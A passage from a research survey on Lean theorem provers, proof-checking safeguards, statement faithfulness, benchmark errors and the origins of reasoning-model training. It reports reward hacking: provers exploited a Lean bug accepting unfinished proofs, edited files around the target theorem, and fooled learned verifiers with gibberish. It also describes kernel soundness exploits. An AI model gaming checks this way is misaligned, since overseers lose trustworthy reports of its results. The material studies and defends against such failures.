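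Newer versions of Lean had already fixed the fault by then. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it affected versions before 4.20.0. *LeanTree* suggests that the small model did better on these problems because it, unlike the large one, had learned to exploit the fault. The small model could have learned this in two ways, since DeepSeek used Lean's verdict both to select proofs for training and as a reward.

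Rute expected the miniF2F score to fall by only one problem, or 0.4 percentage points. The fault mattered more for the claim about a new skill, because the suspicious lemmas were common in the small model's proofs. Another participant in the discussion argued that any model trained by reinforcement learning will use an exploit it finds, because the exploit earns the same reward as a correct proof. He advised developers to use the safest available check during training, even if it is slower, because retraining later costs more.

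### Auditing every accepted proof

In August 2026, Vamshi and Yang re-examined the small DeepSeek model while comparing tree search with plain sampling. They used Lean 4.15.0, which is newer than DeepSeek's version but still has the fault. They had Lean list the axioms that each accepted proof depended on, and removed any proof that used the placeholder axiom for unfinished proofs. The table shows the results on PutnamBench's 659 problems.

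| Method and attempts per problem | Accepted | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling, 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With four times as many attempts, plain sampling produced five more accepted proofs, but only one more passed the audit. More attempts give a model more chances to find a real proof, but also to trigger a fault.

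The audit removed more proofs from the tree search than from plain sampling, but the search also had more proofs accepted. With 128 attempts, the audit removed about 43 percent of the accepted proofs from the search and 44 percent of those from plain sampling. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the false proofs to the search, which still outperformed plain sampling after the audit. These figures come from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

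The same audit covered two other provers and three other benchmarks, and found no other unfinished proofs that Lean had accepted. In one set of 200 physics problems, the DeepSeek model tried the suspicious pattern on only one, and the attempt failed. Vamshi and Yang think the model lacked the knowledge of formal physics needed to create the conditions for the exploit.

### A sudden rise in the pass rate

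The second prover, *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, exploited a gap in the rules on what it could edit. During reinforcement learning, Meituan's team noticed that the model's pass rate on the training problems had risen sharply around step 80. The reward required the file to compile and the target theorem to be unchanged, but the model could edit everything else in the file.

A prover needs some of this freedom, for example to state and prove its own lemmas. But other additions can change what the theorem means or introduce an unproved assumption. Lean can correctly accept such a file because the proof is valid given those changes.

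The team wrote a program that parses the whole file and looks for forbidden changes, added it to the reward, and resumed training from step 80. They compared the model trained with the old reward, at step 100, with the model trained with the repaired reward, at step 96. Each model wrote proofs for 1,024 training problems. The table shows the percentage that passed as the team added each check.

| Checks applied | Old reward | Repaired reward |
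|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 97.9 | 69.8 |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 97.6 | 68.6 |
| Rest of the file also checked | 27.9 | 48.7 |

The repaired model did much worse than the other model by the old standard, but it proved 499 of the problems by the stricter one, compared with 286 for the other model. The other model had therefore learned to write false proofs in place of real ones, which also inflated its score.

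The repair was incomplete, since about a fifth of the repaired model's outputs still passed the old checks but failed the new one. These outputs earned nothing under the new reward. Training had resumed at about the time of the surge, so the model may already have learned some of this behavior.

### Four layers of checking

A sound check has several layers. The first compiles the file, which catches ordinary errors but relies on Lean's front end to report them.

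The second is to list the axioms. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard ones, so any other axiom needs an explanation. The list also reveals proofs that rely on Lean's compiler to run a calculation, which requires trusting far more software than the kernel. In October 2025, Irving (2025) posted a contradiction that used a fault in the compiler, and a developer had a fix ready within five hours. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks ban or restrict proofs that rely on the compiler.

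The third layer is to check the compiled proof again with a separate program. One such tool, lean4checker, reruns Lean's kernel on the proof. Another, nanoda, is an independent kernel written in a different programming language, so it is less likely to share the bugs in Lean's kernel.

The fourth layer compares the submission with a trusted reference. The evaluator keeps a file that states the theorem without a proof, and a program checks that the submission proves the same statement using the same definitions. The table shows which layers would detect the failures described so far and which would detect faults in the kernel.

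| Check | Unfinished proofs (DeepSeek) | Altered files (LongCat) | Kernel faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile the file | No | No | No |
| List the axioms | Yes | Only added axioms | No |
| Check again independently | Not by itself | No | Usually |
| Compare with a reference | Yes | Yes, if it covers definitions | No |

As Rute explained, the false theorem never entered the compiled file in DeepSeek's version of Lean, and the first column depends on this. Because the theorem is missing, a program that checks the file again would find nothing wrong, but a request for the theorem's axioms would fail and expose the problem.

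Two days after that explanation, Rute (2025) called for an official checker that people could safely use on AI-generated proofs, and said that Lean's developers should treat any vulnerability in it as seriously as a kernel bug. Lean now has a tool for this purpose called comparator. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, it checks a submission against a reference file and a list of permitted axioms, and can also run nanoda. Lean's manual calls comparator the "gold standard" for proofs that may be malicious. SafeVerify, also listed on Reservoir, makes a similar comparison between compiled files.

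Large projects can run such checks automatically. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project that lists the axioms of its main theorems every time it compiles. In May 2026, one theorem briefly depended on an unfinished lemma. An audit detected the change fourteen minutes later, and the team proved the lemma. Listing axioms isn't enough, because an unproved claim doesn't appear in the list if someone writes it into the theorem as an assumption. The team needed other checks and human review to catch that.

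All four layers can still pass a proof of the wrong theorem if the reference itself is a bad translation of the original problem.

### Faults in the kernel itself

A kernel can have bugs like any other program. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration that used Lean, explains that a soundness bug lets someone get the kernel to certify a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Several soundness bugs were found in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026, most with the help of AI.

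The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a bug that Patrick Hulin found using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have had simpler ways to interfere. The bug did not affect Comparator.

A more serious fault emerged on 25 July, three days after that release, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a missing check in the kernel. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

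*Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that this fault could also get past comparator. The false disproof had passed a week-old copy of nanoda as well, by exploiting an unrelated bug that nanoda's current version had already fixed. An independent check is still valuable, because the disproof needed a different bug in each of the two programs, but both programs must be up to date.

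De Moura reports that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used a cybersecurity AI system to look for more mistakes in the kernel. Nanoda caught all of the first group it found. Selsam later reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, which Lean's developers fixed in August, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). Nanoda was immune to two of them but accepted a false proof based on the third. Another checker, lean4lean, probably didn't have that fault, but it did have the one behind the Collatz disproof because part of lean4lean was modelled on the official kernel. Using different checkers together is safer than relying on any one of them.

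The developers also made the kernel harder to exploit. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes several safeguards, including one that makes the kernel check rules it has generated. The Lean Kernel Arena now includes tests based on the Collatz exploit. It had five checkers in February 2026, three of them complete, according to Breitner (2026). Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default.

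Some people suggested restricting the programs that a Lean file can run. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could bypass such limits, so the kernel must reject bad input by itself. A longer-term solution is to prove the kernel correct, which the lean4lean project is working on. De Moura says that finishing the relevant part of the proof would have revealed the Collatz fault. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists two other options: independent checkers and a kernel small enough for people to check.

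These reports describe deliberate searches for faults, not accidental discoveries by a prover in training. According to the Lean 4.34.0 release notes, the three later faults matter only for proofs from an untrusted source, since ordinary source code does not trigger them. A prover trained with reinforcement learning should probably count as an untrusted source, because it makes millions of attempts and earns a reward for any that pass.

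### How learned verifiers fail

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) studies two common substitutes for a proof checker in training on ordinary-language mathematics. They are fixed rules that compare a final answer with an answer key, and learned verifiers, which are neural networks trained to judge whether an answer is correct.

More than 99 percent of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules accepted only 86 percent of correct answers on average. For example, they may reject "180 minutes" when the correct answer is given as "3 hours". Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model review the answers that the rules had rejected. A model trained with this combined reward scored 57.3 percent on average across six benchmarks, compared with 55.0 percent for a model trained with the rules alone.

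They then trained the reviewing model to be a better verifier. In tests on answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49 percent, and more of its acceptances were right. But when they used it as a reward, the model in training learned to exploit its errors. After about 450 iterations, the reward surged while GPT-4o's assessment of the same model's answers got worse. Many of the rewarded answers were a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. The best benchmark score in that run was 55.6 percent, barely better than with rules alone.

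One learned verifier, which gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, was harder to fool. About 1 percent or less of the attacks in six representative categories succeeded against it. When Huang and colleagues used it as a reward, its judgements stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training. Size alone was less reliable protection, as a 72-billion-parameter math model accepted wrong answers in 38 percent of one category of attacks.

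A sudden rise in reward was the warning sign for both LongCat-Flash-Prover and the model trained with the learned verifier. The problem is easier to diagnose and fix in a formal system. Meituan's team could identify the forbidden changes, write exact rules against them and apply those rules to every later proof. Huang and colleagues had to rely on GPT-4o to identify false rewards. Its judgements agreed closely with those of people, but it is also a learned model. Training a verifier to reject one kind of gibberish would not guarantee that it rejects other kinds.

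Repairing a formal checker permanently fixes a particular fault, and researchers can rerun old proofs through the new version to see which results still hold. But the repair protects only those who install it. Vamshi and Yang were still using a version of Lean with the front-end fault more than a year after the fix. Without the audit, they would have credited their tree search with solving 44 PutnamBench problems instead of 25.

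## Does an accepted proof prove what was asked?

A proof checker determines whether a proof establishes a formal statement. It has no access to the original problem, so someone must check that the statement matches it. This task has grown because models now write much of the formal text. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean that AI had generated in 11 days.

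### A subtraction that stops at zero

Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, even where ordinary mathematics has no answer. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so 2 − 3 can't be −1, and Lean defines it as 0. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain, 2/0 and the square root of −1 in the real numbers are also 0. These conventions cause no contradictions, but they can change the meaning of a formula.

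Suppose a translator formalises the school identity (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b² and declares a and b to be natural numbers:

```lean
theorem square_of_difference (a b : ℕ) :
    (a - b)^2 = a^2 - 2*a*b + b^2
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, so no prover can prove it. If a is 1 and b is 2, then a − b is 0, so the left-hand side is 0. On the right, 1 − 4 is also 0, and adding 4 gives 4. Replacing ℕ with ℤ, the integers, makes the statement true, and both sides are then 1 for this example.

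The same convention can make a theorem trivial. For example, if ax² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution, then b² − 4ac ≥ 0. If the translator makes a, b and c natural numbers and leaves the conclusion unchanged, a prover can ignore the assumption that a solution exists, because every natural number is at least 0. For x² + x + 1, which has no real root, Lean computes b² − 4ac as 0 instead of −3.

*Formal Conjectures* lists past mistakes unrelated to Lean's arithmetic, including missing brackets, wrong quantifiers, forgotten assumptions, and typos that mathematicians had copied from one publication to the next. If the published statement contains a typo, even a perfect translation of it gives the wrong statement.

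### Why a bad translation can still train a prover

Hubert and colleagues argue that each of the 80 million statements AlphaProof trained on was a valid exercise, whether or not it matched the original problem. Disproving the faulty identity above, for example, is useful training in looking for counterexamples.

In an early experiment, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used language models to translate competition problems into Isabelle. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) credits the paper with showing that a model can do this competitively after seeing only a few examples in its prompt. Only about a quarter of the translations inspected were perfect, but training a prover on proofs of the translated statements still raised its score on miniF2F from 29.6 to 35.2 percent.

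Bad translations harm training, so the developers of DeepSeek-Prover filtered their statements. For *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Meituan's team used a model to discard translations that had changed a problem's meaning. But a moderate number of errors only makes training less efficient.

A single error in the formal statement can make a proof worthless to someone who wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true. The mismatch can also be more obvious, as when the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard found this problem in about 38 of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, as he reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog about how to interpret such code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem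 open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who heard only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily think it did.

### Who checks the translation?

Compiling a statement shows only that it is well formed. If a trusted formal version already exists, a prover can try to prove the new statement equivalent to it, as AlphaProof did when its team trained the translator. A successful proof establishes that the two are logically equivalent, but two unrelated true statements can also pass this check. Most problems have no trusted version to compare with. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) likewise separates the formal part of an evaluation, which Lean can settle exactly, from judging the meaning, which takes people or language models.

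Many researchers use language models to check whether a Lean statement matches the original problem, because few people can read Lean. In back-translation, a model turns the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and a model compares the result with the original problem. Other researchers give a model the Lean statement and the original problem to compare directly. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), the judge grades each translation from 0 to 10, and a translation counts as faithful if it compiles and scores at least 9. The judges in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) check for added or missing assumptions and for changes to numbers, units, domains and quantifiers, and they may answer "uncertain".

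All of these judges are learned verifiers, so they can be wrong. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) measured how often. A translation model called Herald made up to 128 attempts at each problem in miniF2F, and an automated judge based on back-translation found a faithful translation for 97.5 percent of the test problems. Human reviewers who knew Lean agreed for only 62.7 percent. For a second translator, from the developers of Kimina-Prover, the reviewers' figure rose to 90.6 percent, but the judge's rose by only 0.9 points, to 98.4 percent.

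With a single attempt per problem, the error went the other way. People accepted 88.1 percent of the Kimina translator's statements, but the language model judge accepted only 58.6 percent. The judge therefore rejected many good translations, but over 128 attempts it also had many chances to accept a bad one. Suppose that a model never translates a problem correctly, and that the judge wrongly accepts 3 percent of bad translations, with independent mistakes. The chance that it accepts at least one of 128 attempts is then 1 − 0.97^128, or 98 percent. Extra attempts make a false success more likely with a judge like this, although they are safe with a sound proof checker.

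*The Faithfulness Gap* proposes testing a statement by its consequences. The faulty identity would fail this test at a = 1 and b = 2. The approach is promising because a prover can do part of the testing, but a person or another system still has to decide which consequences the original problem should have.

### Errors in the benchmarks

People wrote most of miniF2F's statements by hand, and many of those are wrong too. Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of its 488 Lean statements. Sixteen had been impossible to prove, so even a perfect prover could have solved at most about 97 percent of the uncorrected version. More often, the formal statement was easier than the original problem. Some statements included the answer, added a helpful assumption, or covered only non-negative numbers when the problem was about all real numbers.

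Ospanov and colleagues then made two new versions. In the simplified version, the formal and informal statements match, but the problems may still be easier than in the competition. The competition version restores the original difficulty for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the American AMC contests. If the contest asked for an answer, the prover has to find it. For multiple-choice problems, the prover has to pick an option and prove it correct.

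To see how much this matters, the team gave the ordinary-language problems to the Kimina translator, had people select a faithful translation, and passed it to a prover. The table shows the percentage of test problems that two small provers solved. The "strict" columns exclude proofs of statements that were far easier than the original competition problem.

| Version of miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, all proofs | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, strict | Goedel-Prover-V2, all proofs | Goedel-Prover-V2, strict |
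|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7 | 40.2 | 77.5 | 49.2 |
| Corrected, simplified | 63.5 | 60.2 | 74.2 | 69.7 |
| Corrected, competition | 55.7 | 52.5 | 65.6 | 61.5 |

On the original version of the benchmark, more than a third of the problems that each prover appeared to solve were much easier than the real ones. Correcting the benchmark lowered the scores in the "all proofs" columns but raised the strict scores, because the provers were now working on the right problems. These figures still overstate how well a fully automatic system would do, because people had chosen the translations.

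ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, has similar faults. One problem uses the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)^n, where u = y − 2x, for the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that x and u are swapped. For n = 1, the formula gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, but then the two sides of the original equation are 28 and 40. With x = 1 and u = 2, y is 4 and both sides are 16.

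The Lean version adds a second mistake by leaving out the definition of u, so u can be any integer. The values x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0 satisfy the equation but make the conclusion 0 = 1. Correcting the translation alone would still have left the problem flawed.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to look for such faults automatically. For example, when a program finds a division, it tries to prove that the denominator can't be zero and reports a warning if it fails. Across 13 versions of five benchmarks, containing about 10,000 problems in total, the programs produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample or a contradiction in the assumptions. Many warnings are false alarms and the same problem can appear in several versions, so neither number is an error rate.

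Because of corrections to miniF2F, researchers no longer all use the same test. At least five versions are in wide use, and papers often don't specify which. In May 2025 Rute described the choice facing DeepSeek's team. The version with the best published results, from a group called Numina, contained many false statements and many with contradictory assumptions. The cleanest version, from the company Harmonic, divided the problems differently between validation and testing, and hardly anyone else used it. He asked the team not to make another version without wider agreement.

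An error in a benchmark problem can lower a prover's score by making the statement false, or raise it by making the statement trivial or contradictory. Rute suspected that false statements were more common, in which case a prover would gain a little by switching to a corrected version. Even a small gain matters a great deal for scores near 100 percent. AlphaProof's 99.6 percent on a corrected miniF2F can't be compared directly with a score on an uncorrected version, where some problems have no proof.

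### What people had to check for the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no human-readable paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

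People could know that the hypothesis is true without reading those lines. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof using four questions that Buzzard had set out on Xena eight days before it appeared: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

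Only the first question required people to judge what the mathematics meant. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory and Lean had examined it. It came from a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof.

The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean. If the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor equal to −2(n + 1) for some natural number n, then the real part of s must be 1/2. An expert has to think about each part of this statement. The expression −2(n + 1) covers the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and it uses n + 1 instead of n because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean has to give it one. Lean would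 round 1/2 down to 0 if it were dividing natural numbers, but here 1/2 means one half because the real part of s is a real number.

The release also contained four other theorems, including the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two small files contain all the statements the release is meant to prove, and the other 175,185 files contain the proof.

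Statements are not always this easy to inspect. Buzzard gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently announced it had formalised. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly written by AI, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is reasonable evidence, since a small error in a definition would probably make such a delicate theorem false, but it is unusual to rely on a proof to show that its own statement is right.

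Computers could answer the other three questions. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann code and got the same exported proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. This rules out the possibility that someone changed the definition of the zeta function there while leaving the statement looking the same.

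To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs, one of them comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly.

For the last question, several checkers examined the exported proof, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere with them. They included Lean's own kernel, nanoda, and two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron. The two newer ones come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof, which was valuable extra protection after the summer's kernel faults. Con-leche checked about 1.5 million declarations in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. Some runs had problems. For example, five files exceeded lean4lean's default step limit, but they passed once Sutherland raised it.

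Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. He explained why each of the five formal statements has the intended meaning, and scanned all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. He then compiled the code, listed the axioms, and ran both Lean's kernel and nanoda, without finding any errors. He and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. However, they published enough for others to repeat the checks, so readers don't have to trust the tool.

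On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of only about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The five statements had not changed, so people did not have to examine them again. Rubinstein's group repeated the mechanical checks on the short version, and all six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

Understanding the proof is taking much longer. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November the draft had reached 265 pages. The draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler-looking claims in the language of classical number theory, but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

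## Did reasoning models get their training method from theorem provers?

Theorem provers were at most one of several sources of the training method for reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, using reinforcement learning with automatic checks on its answers. Five months earlier, DeepSeek had used the same algorithm to train a theorem prover, and some of the same people worked on both models. But the algorithm came from research on mathematics in ordinary language, and R1's developers left proofs out of its training data.

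### What the builders of provers wanted

Theorem provers are a useful comparison with safety research only if their builders had aims other than safety. This seems clear for GPT-f. Polu and Sutskever observed that deep learning had succeeded in vision, translation, games and language but hardly at all in reasoning, with the possible exception of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and they hoped theorem proving would help fill that gap.

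Their paper mentions human feedback only in connection with an online tool that let people build Metamath proofs with GPT-f's help. They hoped to collect feedback from its users automatically to make the model more accurate, but they were not studying how to supervise it.

Hubert and colleagues also wanted to improve reasoning, but they used Lean partly because it is hard to verify the reasoning of a model that writes mathematics in ordinary language. They wanted agents "whose reasoning process and outputs can be trusted", even on problems that have no existing human proof. This overlaps with scalable oversight, since Lean lets people rely on a proof that nobody has read.

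Being able to trust a proof is only a small part of supervising the system that wrote it. Suppose an AI agent proves that a payment program never loses money, but copies customer records to another server while doing so. Lean can confirm the proof but can't detect the copying, so someone still has to monitor the agent and decide what it is allowed to do. Much of the work people want from AI, such as medical advice, also has no formal statement for Lean to check.

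### From DeepSeekMath to R1

The sequence is easy to follow in DeepSeek's published papers. All three models in the table were trained with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question.

| Date | Model | What it writes | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | *DeepSeekMath* | Solutions in ordinary language | A learned reward model |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Proofs in Lean | Lean's verdict |
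| January 2025 | R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1 | Reasoning and a final answer | Fixed rules |

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO mainly to avoid the computational burden of the second network that PPO needs. The paper also describes GRPO as well suited to learned reward models, because these are usually trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. Training from human feedback usually relies on such comparisons.

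However, DeepSeekMath's reward model was trained on data from a rule that checked whether the final answer was correct, not on people's preferences. The main difference from using the rule directly is that a learned model can give two correct solutions different scores, while the rule gives both a 1. DeepSeek was therefore already using automatic checks indirectly six months before it published a model trained on the results of Lean's proof checks.

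The same team also tried training on correct solutions without a reward model. In one setup the original model generated all the solutions, and in another the latest version of the model generated them as it trained. The second did about as well early on and clearly better later. Lample and colleagues had found much the same with Evariste in 2022, when provers that fetched a new network every few minutes learned faster.

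For DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, Xin and colleagues replaced the reward model with Lean. They cited DeepSeekMath's success as their reason for using reinforcement learning, so at this step work on ordinary-language mathematics influenced the prover.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training R1-Zero from a base model that had only learned to continue text, with no examples of good reasoning to imitate. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded the correct ones. It checked mathematics answers against an answer key and ran code for programming problems on a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that separated the reasoning from the result in the required format.

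GRPO used these rewards just as it had used Lean's, but the gain was much larger. Over 10,400 training steps, the share of problems that R1-Zero solved in one attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Lean's reward had raised V1.5's score on miniF2F by only 1.2 percentage points, with 128 attempts per problem. The two gains are not directly comparable, because R1-Zero was almost a hundred times larger and reinforcement learning tends to help most when a model has a single attempt. Still, the prover's results gave little reason to expect a gain as large as R1-Zero's.

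R1's training data included 26,000 mathematics questions but no proofs, because Guo and colleagues considered it difficult to determine whether a proof was correct. DeepSeek could already check proofs written in Lean, but using an answer key for R1 was much simpler, because checking in Lean would have required a faithful formal statement of every problem and a model that could write its answers in Lean.

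### Citations and shared authors

Judging by the citations between these papers, provers played a small part. In their discussion of reinforcement learning for reasoning, Guo and colleagues cite methods that train a model on its own correct solutions and methods that reward individual steps, but no provers. Elsewhere they cite "Xin et al., 2024", probably one of the DeepSeek-Prover papers, as an example of using search to get better answers from a model that is already trained.

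GPT-f's influence on later provers is easier to see. Xin and colleagues cite it for expert iteration, which they used to build V1.5's supervised training data. *DeepSeekMath* also cites GPT-f, but for pre-training models on mathematics papers, and reports that this did not help. After such training, one seven-billion-parameter model's score on miniF2F fell from 21.7 percent to 16.4 or 11.9 percent, depending on the collection of papers.

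Researchers don't always cite what influenced them, especially if it was their own earlier work or a conversation with a colleague. The author lists suggest a closer connection. Seven of R1's 18 core contributors also co-wrote the V1.5 paper. One of them, Junxiao Song, was one of the prover's four core authors. According to *DeepSeek-R1*'s contribution statement, Song proposed GRPO and introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics. Daya Guo, who created R1-Zero with Peiyi Wang, was the second author of the first DeepSeek-Prover paper.

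Some of R1's developers therefore knew from experience that GRPO could work with an exact pass-or-fail verdict. But the statement of contributions gives no dates, so it is unclear whether Song introduced the rule-based rewards before or after the work with Lean.

Reasoning models later influenced theorem provers in turn. Eight of R1's core contributors, including Guo, co-authored the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper, which appeared three months after R1. Like R1, V2 could reason at length in ordinary language before giving its answer.

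Guo and colleagues call OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the first reasoning model. OpenAI has published much less about how it trained o1, so GPT-f's influence is harder to trace. But the same people moved between related projects at OpenAI. John Schulman, lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced PPO, read drafts of the GPT-f paper, and Polu and Sutskever credit Harri Edwards, Yura Burda and Vedant Misra with inspiring many of its ideas. All three also co-wrote, with Sutskever, OpenAI's 2021 paper on its code-writing model Codex.

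This is weak evidence of influence, since people in one company often work on several projects. Ideas also moved from code to proofs. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Prover* uses the Codex paper's formula for estimating pass@k.

### Why R1 does not use tree search

Provers such as Evariste and AlphaProof took two main ideas from game-playing programs. They learn from automatic verdicts, and they use a value function to guide a search through a tree of possible moves. R1 also learns from automatic verdicts, but it doesn't use this kind of search.

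Guo and colleagues did try the second, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. They had the model divide its reasoning into marked steps, searched over those steps with a value function, and trained both the model and the value function on the results. But text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and when they limited the number of continuations at each point, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a value function that judged each step well enough for the model to keep improving. They still thought such a search could improve a finished model's answers.

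They also tried process reward models, networks that score each step of a solution. In general reasoning, it was hard to define a single step and even harder to determine whether one was correct. Scoring steps with a learned model also encouraged reward hacking.

Lean avoids much of this difficulty because a tactic is a clearly defined step, and Lean reports exactly what remains to be proved after each one. A search over tactics can therefore reliably track the state of the proof, which may be why tree search worked for provers and not for R1.

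### Other checks that models learned from

Several lines of research outside theorem proving also trained models with checks on their answers. To illustrate them, suppose three boxes hold 12 pencils each, someone removes 5 pencils, and a model must work out how many are left. It writes four solutions, three ending in 31 and one in 41.

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network, called a verifier, to judge solutions to school word problems. The verifier scores each candidate solution, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Once trained, it needs no answer key, but it may give a higher score to a well-written wrong solution than to a correct one. Guo and colleagues cite this work as a way of choosing among many answers. Cobbe and colleagues also released GSM8K, a collection of these problems with answers, which other teams later used to reward models directly.

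STaR, a method from 2022, uses the answer key to select training data. It keeps the three solutions that end in 31, trains the model on them, and repeats with the improved model. GPT-f had used nearly the same loop two years earlier, with Metamath's checker instead of an answer key. Unlike GPT-f, STaR may keep a solution with faulty reasoning. A model will get 31 if it subtracts 5 from one box and then adds the other two, but also if it makes two errors that cancel out.

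A third kind of check applies to computer programs, which are commonly tested by running them on a set of inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. Good tests take work to produce. For some of R1's training data, Guo and colleagues had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs that generated test cases. They discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that exposed known wrong solutions. A wrong program can still pass if no test triggers its mistake. A Lean proof about the program would cover all possible inputs, but someone would first have to state formally what the program should do.

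*Tulu 3* (2024), a project on training open language models, named the general method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its developers describe the method as a simpler form of two existing approaches: STaR-style methods and reinforcement learning from the results of running code. They also credit earlier work that used the same kind of reward for mathematics alone. They do not mention theorem provers when they describe where the method came from.

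### What training from human feedback supplied

In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Guo and colleagues credit the approach to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues.

The *Tulu 3* team took the standard formula for this training and changed one term. For a question x and an answer y, training from human feedback maximises the average of

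r(x, y) − β · KL,

where r is the reward model's score. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards maximises the average of

v(x, y) − β · KL,

where v is 10 if a program finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise. With β at 0.05, the value for their final eight-billion-parameter model, a KL of 20 costs one point, or a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

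They trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions that a program could check. The gains were modest. The eight-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 percent on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5 percent on GSM8K and gained 0.7 points on MATH.

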